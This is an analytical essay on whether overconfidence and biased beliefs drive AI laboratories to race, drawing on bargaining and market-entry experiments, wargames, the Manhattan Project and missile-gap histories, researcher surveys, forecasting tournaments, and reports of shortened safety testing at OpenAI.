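Other evidence links the same bias to costly delays. In *Egocentric Interpretations of Fairness and Interpersonal Conflict* (Thompson and Loewenstein, 1992), participants bargained under the threat of a strike that would cost both sides money. Their ideas of a fair outcome favoured their own side, and strikes lasted longer when this bias was larger. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) also reviews a field study of teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania, which found self-serving views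 of fairness among professional negotiators. The bias therefore also occurs outside the laboratory, among experienced people with real money at stake.

Babcock and Loewenstein concluded that the bias comes from evaluating information selectively, and that bargainers can partly overcome it. In one experiment they reviewed, researchers told participants about the bias and asked them to list the weaknesses of their own case. Of these pairs, 4% failed to settle, compared with 35% of the others. But members of the same group ran this later study, and the smaller effect in the replication is a reason to expect a smaller benefit from the remedy too.

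An AI laboratory is always in the position of the participants who knew their roles first, because its staff know which system is theirs before they see any test results. Laboratories could imitate the other condition by having reviewers judge the results of several laboratories' systems without knowing who built each one. If each laboratory committed to an interpretation before learning which results were its own, it would have less room to excuse its own failures and condemn the same failures in a rival.

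### Entering a market one is likely to lose in

In the contest models, overconfident firms crowd into a race that firms with accurate beliefs would avoid. Camerer and Lovallo tested this idea with small markets in *Overconfidence and Excess Entry* (1999). Participants decided at the same time whether to enter a market that had room for only a few firms. The highest-ranked entrants shared $50, and each entrant ranked too low for a share lost $10. The ranking was random in some rounds and depended on participants' skill in others.

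According to the Innovation Growth Lab, a research organisation that summarises such trials, entrants made an average combined profit of $16.87 per round when the ranking was random and an average combined loss of $1.56 when it depended on skill. Together, they lost money in 6% of the random rounds and 42% of the skill rounds. Since each surplus entrant cost the group $10, roughly two more people must have entered in a typical skill round than in a typical random one.

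People who simply like risk would enter too often in both kinds of round. But participants entered more often when skill decided the ranking, which suggests that they thought they were better than the other entrants, although some may just have enjoyed testing their ability.

*Overconfidence*, a set of teaching notes by Collins, describes what Camerer and Lovallo called "reference group neglect". Some participants had volunteered knowing that skill would affect their earnings. They seem to have forgotten that everyone else in the room had volunteered for the same reason, and so was probably good at the task too. The founders of an AI laboratory may make a similar mistake. They might be right that they are far better than most engineers, but their competitors come from the same small group of exceptional engineers.

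The result may not hold for every kind of market. Collins also reports a 2007 experiment by Moore and colleagues, in which too many people entered markets that looked easy and too few entered markets that looked hard. This matches the pattern in the quiz experiments. If developing safe and advanced AI looks hard, we would expect too few laboratories to enter, and something else, such as the size of the prize, would have to explain why so many have entered. But a founder may think of the task as raising money and training a larger model, which might look easy after several years of rapid progress.

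Danková and Servátka (2019), in *Gender Robustness of Overconfidence and Excess Entry*, pointed out that most of Camerer and Lovallo's sessions consisted entirely of men, so the original result is weak evidence about people in general. That may matter less for AI laboratories if the people who run them are also mostly men, but the volunteers could differ from chief executives in many other ways.

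Even if the finding is correct, it concerns the decision to enter and provides little evidence about how much people rush afterwards. Participants risked $10 of their own money. They could harm the other entrants only by taking a place in the ranking, and they did not choose how carefully to develop anything.

### Confidence and attack in wargames

Participants in wargames can harm one another, which makes these experiments more like a situation of shared danger. In *Overconfidence in Wargames* (2006), Johnson, McDermott and colleagues had people play the leaders of two countries in conflict over a valuable resource. Before the game, each player predicted their rank among the 200 participants, with 1 as the best.

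Players who later launched an unprovoked attack had predicted a rank of 60 on average, and those who avoided war had predicted 75. Accurate predictions across all players would have averaged about 100, so both groups were overconfident, the attackers somewhat more. Men were more overconfident than women.

In this wargame, the players who expected to do best tended to do worst. In the model in *The Evolution of Overconfidence*, which Johnson wrote with Fowler three years later, overconfidence succeeds only if the prize is large enough compared with the damage from fighting. Fighting in the wargame may have been too damaging relative to the prize, which would reconcile the two results.

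The link between confidence and attack is only a correlation, because the experiment did not randomly assign players to be confident. Aggressive people might both enjoy attacking and boast about their prospects, without one causing the other. The 15-place difference is also small compared with the overconfidence both groups shared, so a player's predicted rank would be a poor guide to whether that player would attack.

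Johnson, McDermott and colleagues (2012) later asked people how they would respond to imagined international crises, such as the taking of hostages. Those who were more confident that their chosen policy would succeed tended to choose more aggressive policies. This supports the earlier finding in a different setting. But this result is also ambiguous, because people who have picked an aggressive policy may exaggerate its chances of success to justify the choice.

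A better test for AI races would change people's confidence directly. Researchers could give some participants flattering feedback about their skill and others accurate feedback, then have both groups play a race game in which a catastrophe would harm every player. If the flattered group released earlier, that would be evidence that overconfidence causes haste. They would also need to vary what participants heard about their rivals, because in the models, believing that you are safer than a rival has a much larger effect than believing that everyone is safe.

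### What role-players do

Role-play exercises lack this kind of control but are more realistic. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons from Intelligence Rising, a game in which players act as governments and AI companies and explore how the technology might develop over the coming years. The game's designers began work in 2018. In the first version, players improvised without formal rules, and later versions added structure.

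Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues based their conclusions on 43 games over four years. Races between the players tended to destabilise the simulated world. Players often negotiated international agreements to contain the danger, but the agreements were fragile. Cybersecurity and sudden crises could also change the course of a game. The two-player experiments leave out agreements, cybersecurity and crises. In the AI-race experiment, players could not talk to a rival, steal its technology or sign a treaty.

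However, the exercises are much weaker evidence about bias than the experiments. The findings come from structured interviews with three senior facilitators, who had to recall and interpret what they had seen. They may have given more weight to a memorable game in which a treaty collapsed than to several uneventful ones. They also knew a great deal about AI risk, so confirmation bias could have affected which patterns they noticed.

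The game itself could have produced some of the results. One of its purposes is to raise awareness of catastrophic risks from AI, and its designers decide how dangerous the technology is and how much a lead is worth. Players who race under those rules may be responding sensibly to incentives the designers built in. Players also lose nothing if the simulated world ends, so they may gamble more freely than a real executive would. Or they may act more responsibly than an executive would, because colleagues are watching.

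Before each turn, facilitators of these exercises could ask players to write down how safe they think their own system is, how safe they think each rival's is, and how likely each rival is to release. They could then compare these estimates with how safe each system was under the game's rules and whether each rival released. Over dozens of games, the comparisons would show whether players err in a consistent direction and whether those who err most release first.

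## Wrong beliefs in earlier arms races

Unlike players in a role-play, leaders in actual arms races knew that their choices had real consequences, and their memos show what they believed about their rivals at the time. In two American cases, the Manhattan Project and the missile build-up around 1960, the rival was doing far less than the Americans feared. Haydn Belfield's essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Are you really in a race?*, uses both cases to warn people who fear losing a race to AGI. The cases also help show whether a race stops once its leaders learn that they were wrong about the rival.

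### The German bomb

The United States and Britain began work on an atomic bomb largely because they feared that Germany would build one first. They had good reason to fear this, since scientists in Germany had split uranium in 1938 and, according to the Nuclear Museum, many people thought Germany might be two years ahead. According to HistoryNet, the Germans also quickly rebuilt a Norwegian plant that made heavy water for reactors after Allied attacks damaged it.

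In June 1942, Arthur Compton, who headed the project's laboratory in Chicago, warned that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, "they should be dropping fission bombs on us in 1943". The historian Alex Wellerstein, who quotes the memo on his blog Restricted Data, notes that Compton had no intelligence about the German work. Compton assumed that German physicists understood as much as his own did. They knew that a bomb was possible, but expected it to be harder to build than the Americans did. While the Americans were moving from research to production, Germany decided not to, because its officials and scientists expected to win the war before a bomb could be ready, according to Physics Today's *The elusive truth of Farm Hall*.

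| Date | Belief | Evidence | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1942 | Germany may be ahead | German expertise and an early start, but almost no intelligence | The Americans start trying to build a bomb |
| End of 1943 | The British think the German program is going nowhere, but the Americans are unsure | Werner Heisenberg, the leading German physicist, is easy to track, and there are no signs of large factories | Work continues |
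| November 1944 | The scientific head of an Allied intelligence mission concludes that Germany has no bomb | Captured papers, interviews and tests of river water | Work continues, and one scientist leaves |
| Spring 1945 | The Allies are certain | The capture of German scientists and materials, then Germany's surrender | Work continues, with Japan as the target |

General Leslie Groves, the director of the Manhattan Project, told the British in January 1944 that he agreed Germany was unlikely to use an atomic weapon. But he wrote that reports of German raw materials and the early interest of German scientists "must be explained away" before the Allies could safely disregard the danger.

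An unbiased director could have written the same letter, so it does not prove that Groves was resisting evidence he did not want to believe. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the Allies would have lost 1,000 units of value if Germany alone had the bomb, and that they could prevent this loss by giving up 10 units to finish first. Continuing was then worthwhile as long as the chance of a German bomb was above 1%. If the British report lowered the estimated chance from 30% to 5%, a director who fully accepted the report would still have continued, as would one who ignored it.

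Preston (2017), a student thesis, attributes the Allied effort to this kind of uncertainty, combined with fear of the worst case. Wellerstein thinks Compton's fears were genuine but also self-serving, because they supported his wish to speed up the American program. He also thinks the uncertainty was convenient for Groves, who could use the possibility of a German bomb to justify almost anything. In February 1944, Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, told members of Congress that "we are probably in a race with the enemy". By June he was describing the race in the past tense, so he was using the German threat to justify work already done. The belief therefore seems to have begun as honest uncertainty in 1942 and become more of a convenient justification by 1944.

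### Why the work continued

The Alsos intelligence mission followed the Allied armies into Europe to find out how far German scientists had got toward a bomb. The Concord Review's *A German Bomb* (2023) describes how the mission seized the papers of Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, a close collaborator of Heisenberg, in Strasbourg in November 1944. Samuel Goudsmit, the mission's scientific leader, concluded that Germany had no bomb and was unlikely to get one in a reasonable time. Groves received the news but apparently kept some doubts until the following spring.

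Germany's surrender in May 1945 removed those doubts. The project continued, and three months later the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki. This suggests that fear of a German bomb was no longer the main reason for the project.

The obvious explanation is that the United States was still at war with Japan. On this reading, the project continued because it had found another purpose, not because anyone clung to a false belief. Officials had considered using the bomb against Japan well before the Alsos mission reached Strasbourg. In June 1943, Vannevar Bush, who oversaw American wartime research, told President Roosevelt that the program's emphasis would shift if they planned to do so. Many of the scientists seem not to have known this. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, said in an interview for IEER's *Always the Target* that the scientists had never thought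 of using the bomb against Japan.

Rotblat left the Manhattan Project in December 1944, apparently the only scientist to quit once the German threat had faded. In *Leaving the bomb project* (1985), he wrote that he had joined to deter Hitler from using a bomb, and that he no longer had a reason to be there when he learned that Germany had abandoned its project. He had also concluded that the Germans were unlikely to build a bomb first, since even the Americans were making slow progress.

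Rotblat said the most common reason other scientists stayed was curiosity about whether the bomb would work. Some thought it would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and others feared that leaving would hurt their careers. He believed most had no moral scruples and were content to let others decide how to use their work. He also recalled Groves saying at a dinner in March 1944 that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets.

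This is valuable testimony, but Rotblat published it forty years later and said he had left out personal matters. His wife was missing in Poland, and his superior, James Chadwick, thought his return to Liverpool would benefit British physics. His biographer Andrew Brown (2025), in *The physicist who fought war and cancer*, calls the circumstances of his departure "far more complicated" than the 1985 account, though no less noble.

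Rotblat's accounts also differ on what made him leave. He told a correspondent, who wrote about him in The New York Review of Books in 2005, that it was the news from Strasbourg. According to a summary of an interview held by Digital Commonwealth, he left because he realized the bomb would not be ready before the war in Europe ended. The 1985 essay mentions both reasons. All the versions agree that he took part because of Germany, so they are good evidence of his motive but weaker evidence of which news made him leave. What he wrote about his colleagues is weaker evidence still, because it relies on his memory of conversations, some of them held long afterwards.

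Secrecy limited the effect of Joseph Rotblat's decision to leave the Manhattan Project. Security officials forbade him to discuss his reasons, and he agreed to say that he was worried about his wife. His colleagues therefore could not learn from his departure that the German threat had faded, or that one of them considered this a reason to stop.

### The missile gap

The Soviet Union tested its first intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) in August 1957 and launched the first satellite, Sputnik, that October. In November the Gaither Report, a study for the American government, warned that the United States was falling behind in missiles. Daniel Ellsberg, who began working at RAND in 1958, recalled that the alarm peaked that summer. Belfield, citing Ellsberg's memoir, reports that the Air Force and the CIA expected the Soviets to have several hundred ICBMs by 1960 or 1961 and thousands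 later in the decade. A surprise attack might then have destroyed most American bombers before they could retaliate.

The forecasts had fallen somewhat by 1960, and the agencies disagreed about them (*Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack*, CIA memo, May 1961). In June 1961 the agencies jointly estimated that the Soviets had 50 to 100 operational launchers. Over the summer, intelligence officials came to think this was "probably too high", according to a document from the State Department's Office of the Historian. On 21 September the agencies replaced the June estimate with *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961).

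| Source of the estimate | Soviet ICBMs ready to launch in 1961 | Forecast for mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|
| Air Force, 1960 | 200 | 700 |
| CIA, 1960 | 150 | 400 |
| Army and Navy, 1960 | 50 | 200 |
| Joint estimate, September 1961 | 10–25 | 75–125 |
| Air Force dissent, September 1961 | About 50 | About 250 |

(Ellsberg remembered the corrected figure as exactly four missiles, and Belfield dates the correction to June. The official documents support neither.)

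The agencies said they now had much better information about Soviet test ranges and possible missile sites, and concluded that in about 1958 Soviet leaders had decided to deploy only a few of their cumbersome first missiles while developing a better one. The American mistake was much like Compton's, because in both cases the rival had the knowledge to race and the Americans were wrong about whether it would choose to.

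Every agency's forecast for 1961 was too high. Even the Army and Navy expected at least twice as many Soviet missiles as the September estimate. Repeated errors in one direction can suggest bias only if the forecasters had better evidence available, and much of the evidence behind the correction was new. Soviet leaders had also deceived the agencies. Nikita Khrushchev claimed to be turning out missiles "like sausages", and the agencies noted in September that the Soviets had worked hard in their propaganda to suggest great ICBM strength. The agencies' shared error therefore seems to have come mostly from honest uncertainty.

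The agencies' disagreements look more like self-interest. The Air Force, which ran the American ICBM force and would benefit most from a larger one, gave the highest figures for Soviet ICBMs. The Army and Navy, which competed with it for money, gave the lowest. This pattern can't show whether Air Force analysts exaggerated deliberately or sincerely believed what suited their service. They responded to the new evidence by cutting their forecast for mid-1963 from 700 to about 250, but this was still at least twice the figure the other agencies accepted.

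### Building after the correction

On 21 October 1961, Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy secretary of defense, gave a speech that let Soviet leaders know the Americans no longer believed in the missile gap. By Ellsberg's count, the United States had about forty ICBMs at the time, and any gap was in its favor.

The United States kept building missiles after it corrected its estimate of Soviet strength. According to the military writer Gresham, the head of the Strategic Air Command was pressing for some 10,000 Minuteman missiles, about ten times as many as the country eventually built. The correction may have helped Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, resist such demands. But 10,000 was so far above even the Air Force's forecasts of Soviet strength that he might have refused anyway.

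The roughly 1,000 missiles that the United States built were still at least eight times the number that the agencies expected the Soviets to have in mid-1963. Reasonable caution explains part of the gap. In the September estimate, the agencies still believed that Soviet leaders wanted several hundred ICBMs, and thought the Soviets could add 100 to 150 launchers a year from about 1963. At that pace, the Soviets would have had between 475 and 725 by mid-1967. A planner who fully accepted the correction could have justified building several hundred missiles, but a force of 1,000 needs further explanation, such as a wish to stay well ahead.

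Domestic politics is another possible explanation. John F. Kennedy had attacked the previous administration over the missile gap in the 1960 election campaign, and cutting the program a year later would have been awkward for him. The Air Force also wanted the missiles regardless of what the Soviets had. This explanation is plausible, but it relies on who stood to gain, which is weaker evidence than a record of how officials chose the final number.

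The Soviet Union did not stay behind in missiles. By October 1972 it had an estimated 1,527 ICBM launchers, according to an American intelligence document published by The Black Vault. The CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development* acknowledges that forecasters in the 1960s failed to see how much Soviet leaders would sacrifice to match or exceed the American force. After first expecting too many Soviet missiles, the forecasters had come to expect too few. The American build-up had helped create a real race by giving the Soviets an actual lead to close.

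Even the way the Americans announced the correction may have done harm. Belfield notes that Gilpatric spoke during a Soviet Party Congress, four days after Khrushchev withdrew an ultimatum over Germany, and that the speech may have looked like a deliberate humiliation. He suggests it may have contributed to the Cuban missile crisis a year later. The effect of one speech is hard to isolate, but publicly telling a rival that it is far behind gives it a reason to catch up.

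### From weapons to AI releases

The two cases show that a race can outlast the belief that started it, but not how often this happens, because Belfield chose them as examples of mistaken races. He suggests the mistakes brought the atomic bomb forward by perhaps a decade and the stockpiling of ICBMs by about five years. Both figures assume nobody would have found another reason to hurry, which is doubtful when one country was at war and the other had already tested a missile.

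Belfield also mentions other races based on mistaken beliefs. In the mid-1950s, American analysts expected the Soviets to have hundreds of long-range bombers, and the United States built up a fleet of over 2,500. The Soviets produced only 93 of the model that the analysts had in mind. In 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, and it did, but the Soviets assumed that the Americans would cheat and built the largest biological weapons program in history. That case fits well with Jervis's argument that states are too pessimistic about their rivals' intentions, since the Soviets didn't believe public information that was true.

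Rivals have also underestimated each other. American officials expected the Soviets to take a decade to build an atomic bomb, but they took four years. Goudsmit told the Senate, according to Time, that German physicists had thought atomic weapons were a hundred years away and that the Allies were even further from success than they were. To find out how often correcting a belief stops a race, historians would need to count these cases as well as races that ended quietly when someone noticed a mistake, which are probably the easiest to miss.

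Commercial AI releases differ from both cases in ways that limit the comparison. AI companies can see that they have rivals, because those rivals sell products and publish test results, but they can't easily tell how soon a rival will release its next system or how safe it will be. Doubt about whether a race exists at all applies better to the United States and China. Correcting a mistake about AI would also be harder because, as Rendall and colleagues point out, nobody can count AI capabilities as they can count planes or missiles.

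The danger is different too. Missiles and atomic bombs threatened people mainly because governments might use them on purpose, so a few more months of testing would not have made the world much safer. The closest parallel to a shared catastrophe is the fear that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Belfield lists Heisenberg's failure to rule this out as one of the reasons Germany held back.

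Finally, a weapons program loses its original purpose when it no longer has a rival, but an AI company can earn money from a release even without one. A company that discovered its rival was a year behind would therefore have no reason to abandon its system, but it could test for longer. If it kept its old release date without another good reason, it would be like a weapons program that continued after people stopped holding the belief that started it.

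## Surveys and forecasts of what developers believe

Few internal memos from AI laboratories are public, so evidence about what developers believe comes mainly from surveys, interviews, public statements and forecasts. Many people who build AI think it could cause a global catastrophe, and experts have repeatedly underestimated how fast it would improve. But no published survey appears to measure whether developers believe their own laboratory is safer than its rivals, which is the belief that matters most in the race models.

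### Estimates of the danger

AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, collected answers for its fourth survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the group wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading AI venues in 2023. About one in ten replied, and the group analyzed 1,580 of the responses.

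The researchers estimated how likely future AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Their mean answer was 18.3% and their median was 10%, up from 5% a year earlier. They disagreed widely, as Hanania noted in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* A quarter answered 1% or less, and a quarter answered 25% or more.

These respondents may include few people who work at the laboratories that are racing. AI Impacts thinks its sample probably contains too few of them, because the leading companies now publish less at the venues it drew on. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 study, is based on the views of 272 experts on AI risk, only nine of whom reported working at a frontier AI company.

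Some laboratory staff have estimated the chance of human extinction. Palisade Research, a nonprofit, published interviews with twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts the chance at about one half. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts it at 10% or more. According to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, put it above 10% for the next decade but called the risk from present models low.

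The people Palisade interviewed don't dismiss the danger, but they may not be typical. Palisade acknowledges that it found them through its own contacts, that people with something to say were more likely to take part, and that safety teams were overrepresented. Colleagues who think the risk is negligible have less reason to give an interview about it.

### The missing comparison

Even a perfect survey of overall risk would not show whether developers think they are safer than their rivals. Suppose two employees both put the probability of a catastrophe at 20%. The first thinks the risk is 20% whoever wins the race. The second thinks it is 10% if her own laboratory wins and 30% if a rival does, and considers both outcomes equally likely. They would give AI Impacts the same answer, but with D at 1,000, the first has no saviour premium and the second has one of 200.

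In an April 2023 poll, 23 employees of the AI company Conjecture estimated the risk of extinction from AI. *Conjecture internal survey* notes that their estimates already allowed for safety work by Conjecture and others, and would probably be higher without it. But the employees weren't asked how much of the reduction came from Conjecture's own work, or how they would feel about a rival developing the technology first.

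Jacob Coxon, who worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, compared the two when he resigned in September 2026. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* quotes him as writing that many people at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". He wrote that people at Anthropic understood the stakes but were locked in a race to get there first. He considered neither company responsible. If he is right about Anthropic, its staff raced despite understanding the danger, but he did not say whether they did so because they thought themselves safer.

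### Forecasts that have come due

Forecasts about AI progress are easier to check. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a forecasting tournament for 169 domain experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records). One question was when an AI system would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which happened in July 2025. The table, from the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, gives the probabilities the two groups had assigned to this and three other results.

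| What AI achieved | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Gold-medal level at the Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Score on MATH, a mathematics test | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |

If the four results were independent, the chance of all four would be about 1 in 500 by the experts' figures. But progress in language models raises scores on all such tests, so the experts may have made one large mistake rather than four. The same tournament's forecasts for green hydrogen and capturing carbon dioxide from the air were much too optimistic, so the experts did not underestimate technology in general.

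It is less clear that the experts were biased, because they may have made good use of what they knew in 2022. Individual forecasters did not beat a simple rule that extended the current trend, which suggests that some neglected available evidence. But that comparison covers all 38 questions that had come due, many of them about rare events or things that change slowly.

More recent forecasts have erred in the same direction. In late 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts how well the best model would do on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. Under the question's rules, the final score for 2026 could still be higher but can't be lower. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and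 Development* concluded that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress. A reader replied that the model had solved five of the 15 problems, so the experts' error amounts to about three problems.

The panel may also have underestimated progress in spring 2026. The median expert predicted that by the end of the year, the best model would complete software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours, with an 80% success rate. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that an early version of Anthropic's Mythos reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed. The forecast would be right only if progress almost stopped for the next seven months.

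The AI Impacts surveys show a similar drift. Researchers' median date for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people was 2061 in the 2016 survey, then 2059, 2047 and 2042 in the next three. If forecasters made full use of the evidence, nobody could predict the direction of their next revision. Three revisions in the same direction are only weak evidence that they didn't, because this would happen by chance one time in four and different people answered each survey.

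None of this shows that the heads of AI laboratories underestimate progress. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that nearly all of the panel's forecasts fell far short of those leaders' predictions. The leaders may have been more accurate than the panel, or they may have overestimated progress. Individual experts can err in both directions at once. One forecaster who wrote for the blog Planned Obsolescence registered predictions for 2025 that were somewhat too high for test scores and much too low for AI revenue.

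### What underestimating progress would do to a release

A laboratory that underestimates its own system may not test for abilities it doesn't expect the system to have. It may also set D too low because it thinks a failure would do little damage. Expectations about progress affect estimates of danger. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave a 2% chance of an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 if progress is slow, and a 10% chance if it is rapid.

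But the same laboratory may also underestimate its rivals, and so expect more time for testing. In the first invented example, where D was 1,000, a laboratory could release now or test for three more months. Suppose the evidence supports a 60% chance that the rival will release during those three months.

| What the laboratory believes | Value of releasing now | Value of testing |
|---|---|---|
| What the evidence supports | −20 | −33 |
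| The rival has only a 25% chance of releasing | −20 | 26 |
| The same, and D is 500 | 30 | 46 |
| The same, and D is 200 | 60 | 58 |

A laboratory with accurate beliefs releases now, but one that underestimates its rival's progress tests first, even if it also underestimates the harm from a catastrophe, D, by half. It releases now only if it puts D below about 233, less than a quarter of the true figure. Underestimating a rival's progress could therefore make the race safer, particularly if both laboratories do it, since each would then give the other time to test.

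### Developers who say they make the race safer

Several leaders of AI companies have argued that their own participation reduces the danger. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 10% to 25%. The JLW Newsletter (2026) describes his reasoning as a bet that others will build the technology anyway, so laboratories that focus on safety should be at the frontier. Tan cites Elon Musk's more direct case for xAI, that it has the safer system.

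OpenAI gave a different reason in a November 2025 statement, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Extreme Risk Transparency Engagement* (2025). The company called the risks of superintelligent systems potentially catastrophic and argued that empirical safety research could help the world decide whether the whole field should slow down. A laboratory could believe this without thinking itself safer than its rivals, because everyone could use its findings.

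Employees make similar arguments about themselves. Nanda told Palisade that he would leave Google DeepMind if he didn't believe his work directly reduced the risks. Irving thinks the companies exaggerate how far the race is purely a coordination problem, and that any of them could stop on its own.

A developer's claim to be safer than its rivals barely changes the odds that it believes so. Suppose a developer that thinks itself safer would make the claim 95% of the time, and one that doesn't would still make it 90% of the time. An outsider who thought it 50% likely that the developer believed itself safer would raise that to only 51% after hearing the claim. An admission that a rival was safer would be much stronger evidence of what the developer believes, because developers have good reason not to make one.

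It is also hard to tell which way people's interests distort what they say about the danger. A warning can make a company's product sound powerful, while reassurance can keep customers and regulators calm. Coxon claims that executives express fears in private that they tone down for the press. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind told Palisade that people were right to be suspicious of her because a laboratory pays her salary. Employees who resign no longer have that salary to protect, but they may have other interests, such as justifying their decision to leave.

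### Why a risk estimate is hard to call biased

Public estimates of the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI range from nearly zero to 99%, according to *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). Many of these estimates must be far from the truth, but the outcome would do little to show which ones.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes 22 people who tried to resolve their disagreement. The concerned group put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. If the catastrophe happens, there may be nobody alive to compare the forecasts. If the century ends without one, an observer who started out thinking either group was equally likely to be right should be only 56% sure that the sceptics were right, because the concerned group also considered this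 outcome likely.

Forecasters' accuracy on short-term questions also does little to show which side is right about long-term risk. In the 2022 tournament, participants' accuracy had almost no correlation with their views on that risk.

Answers also depend heavily on the question. The researchers who gave 2042 as the median date for machines that outperform people at every task gave 2098 for the automation of every occupation, and AI Impacts could not fully explain the gap. Some statements are too vague to check later because they lack a number or date. For example, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, a prominent safety researcher, warned of a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term.

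### A survey that could measure the bias

A better survey would ask laboratory staff about smaller events whose outcomes will be known soon, and would ask the same questions about every laboratory. An independent organisation could draw a random sample from staff lists, add the people who approve releases, and keep the answers anonymous. Each person would estimate the probability that each laboratory's next major system will go a year without a serious incident, with "serious incident" defined in advance. They would also estimate how likely each rival is to release within six months.

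Survey questions should ask for probabilities directly. *A major flaw*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes the Forecasting Research Institute for asking panelists what share of the panel would later choose each scenario. Someone who is 51% sure that the share will be 30% gives the same answer as someone who is 99% sure of it.

The table shows invented results for three laboratories. Each figure is the average probability that a system will go a year without a serious incident.

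| Who answers | A's system | B's system | C's system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff of A | 90% | 80% | 80% |
| Staff of B | 85% | 85% | 75% |
| Staff of C | 85% | 75% | 85% |

Staff rate their own laboratory at 87% on average, while outsiders rate the same three laboratories at 80% on average. Outsiders also rate A highest, so A's staff may be right that it is the safest of the three, but they still rate it five points higher than outsiders do.

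A gap like this does not yet prove bias, because staff know more about their own safety work. The organisation should next show everyone the same test results and ask again. If the gap remains, private information is a less likely explanation. Hiding the laboratories' names from some participants would show whether people judge their own laboratory's results more favourably.

The gap could also come from who chooses to work where. If people join the laboratory they think is safest, each laboratory ends up with staff who happened to overestimate its safety, even if nobody started with a bias towards any laboratory. Surveying people before and after they change employers would help distinguish this from loyalty that develops on the job. In either case, the people making a laboratory's release decisions would overrate it.

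Finally, the organisation should compare the answers with what happens. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* describes a small precedent. Before that 2026 experiment began, twelve of its coauthors estimated the probability that an AI agent would write a paper that met a high standard. Their estimates ranged from 10% or less to 95%. The researchers whose questions the agents had tackled then rejected both results, which counts against the 95% estimate but does little to show which of the others was more accurate. A survey of laboratories would have the same difficulty, because with only a few releases a year, it would take a long time to learn whether forecasts of 90% were too high. It would show sooner whether staff expect rivals to release earlier than the rivals actually do, because forecasts of whether each rival will release within six months can all be checked when the six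 months end.

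## Release and pause decisions at AI laboratories

No published survey shows whether developers overrate their own laboratory, but company documents and news reports record some of their decisions, what each laboratory knew at the time, and the reasons it gave. OpenAI has shortened its testing since 2024. Both OpenAI and Anthropic have tied their safety rules to what rivals do and have stopped some training after warnings.

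A single early release fits almost any explanation. A laboratory's decisions after a warning are more informative because the explanations predict different responses.

| Explanation | What the laboratory does before a release | What it does after a warning |
|---|---|---|
| An unbiased race | Tests for less time when a rival is close | Pauses if the news is about its own system, or if the pause is too short to cost it its place |
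| Overrating itself | Decides too soon that its safeguards are sufficient | Restarts early and suffers a similar failure |
| Misjudging the rival | Hurries to beat a release that comes later than it expected | Refuses to stop because it wrongly expects the rival to carry on |
| Ignoring evidence | Drops or dismisses tests that might bring bad news | Carries on until outsiders force it to stop |

### Shorter testing in 2024 and 2025

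OpenAI announced its model GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. In July the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed the model's tests for catastrophic risks into about a week to meet the launch date. No catastrophe followed the release, but one employee told the newspaper that the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe.

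The party suggests that managers didn't expect the tests to change the date. They may have been overconfident, or they may have judged correctly that the model was too weak to be very dangerous. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rules for severe risks, supports the second explanation. It attributes OpenAI's confidence in its earlier models to their being too limited to pose severe risks, even without safeguards. The absence of a catastrophe doesn't show which explanation is right, because a weak model wouldn't have caused one however badly OpenAI had tested it.

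In April 2025, The Decoder noted reports that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. The Financial Times reported that testers who once had months now had days. That month, OpenAI wrote in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it had built automated tests because it could now improve its models more often, and that experts would still do some deeper checks.

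Automation could make a short test as good as a long one if it sped up the work enough. On Tan's curve, p depends on the time spent on safety multiplied by the rate of progress, so cutting six months to one week would leave p unchanged only if the work went 26 times as fast.

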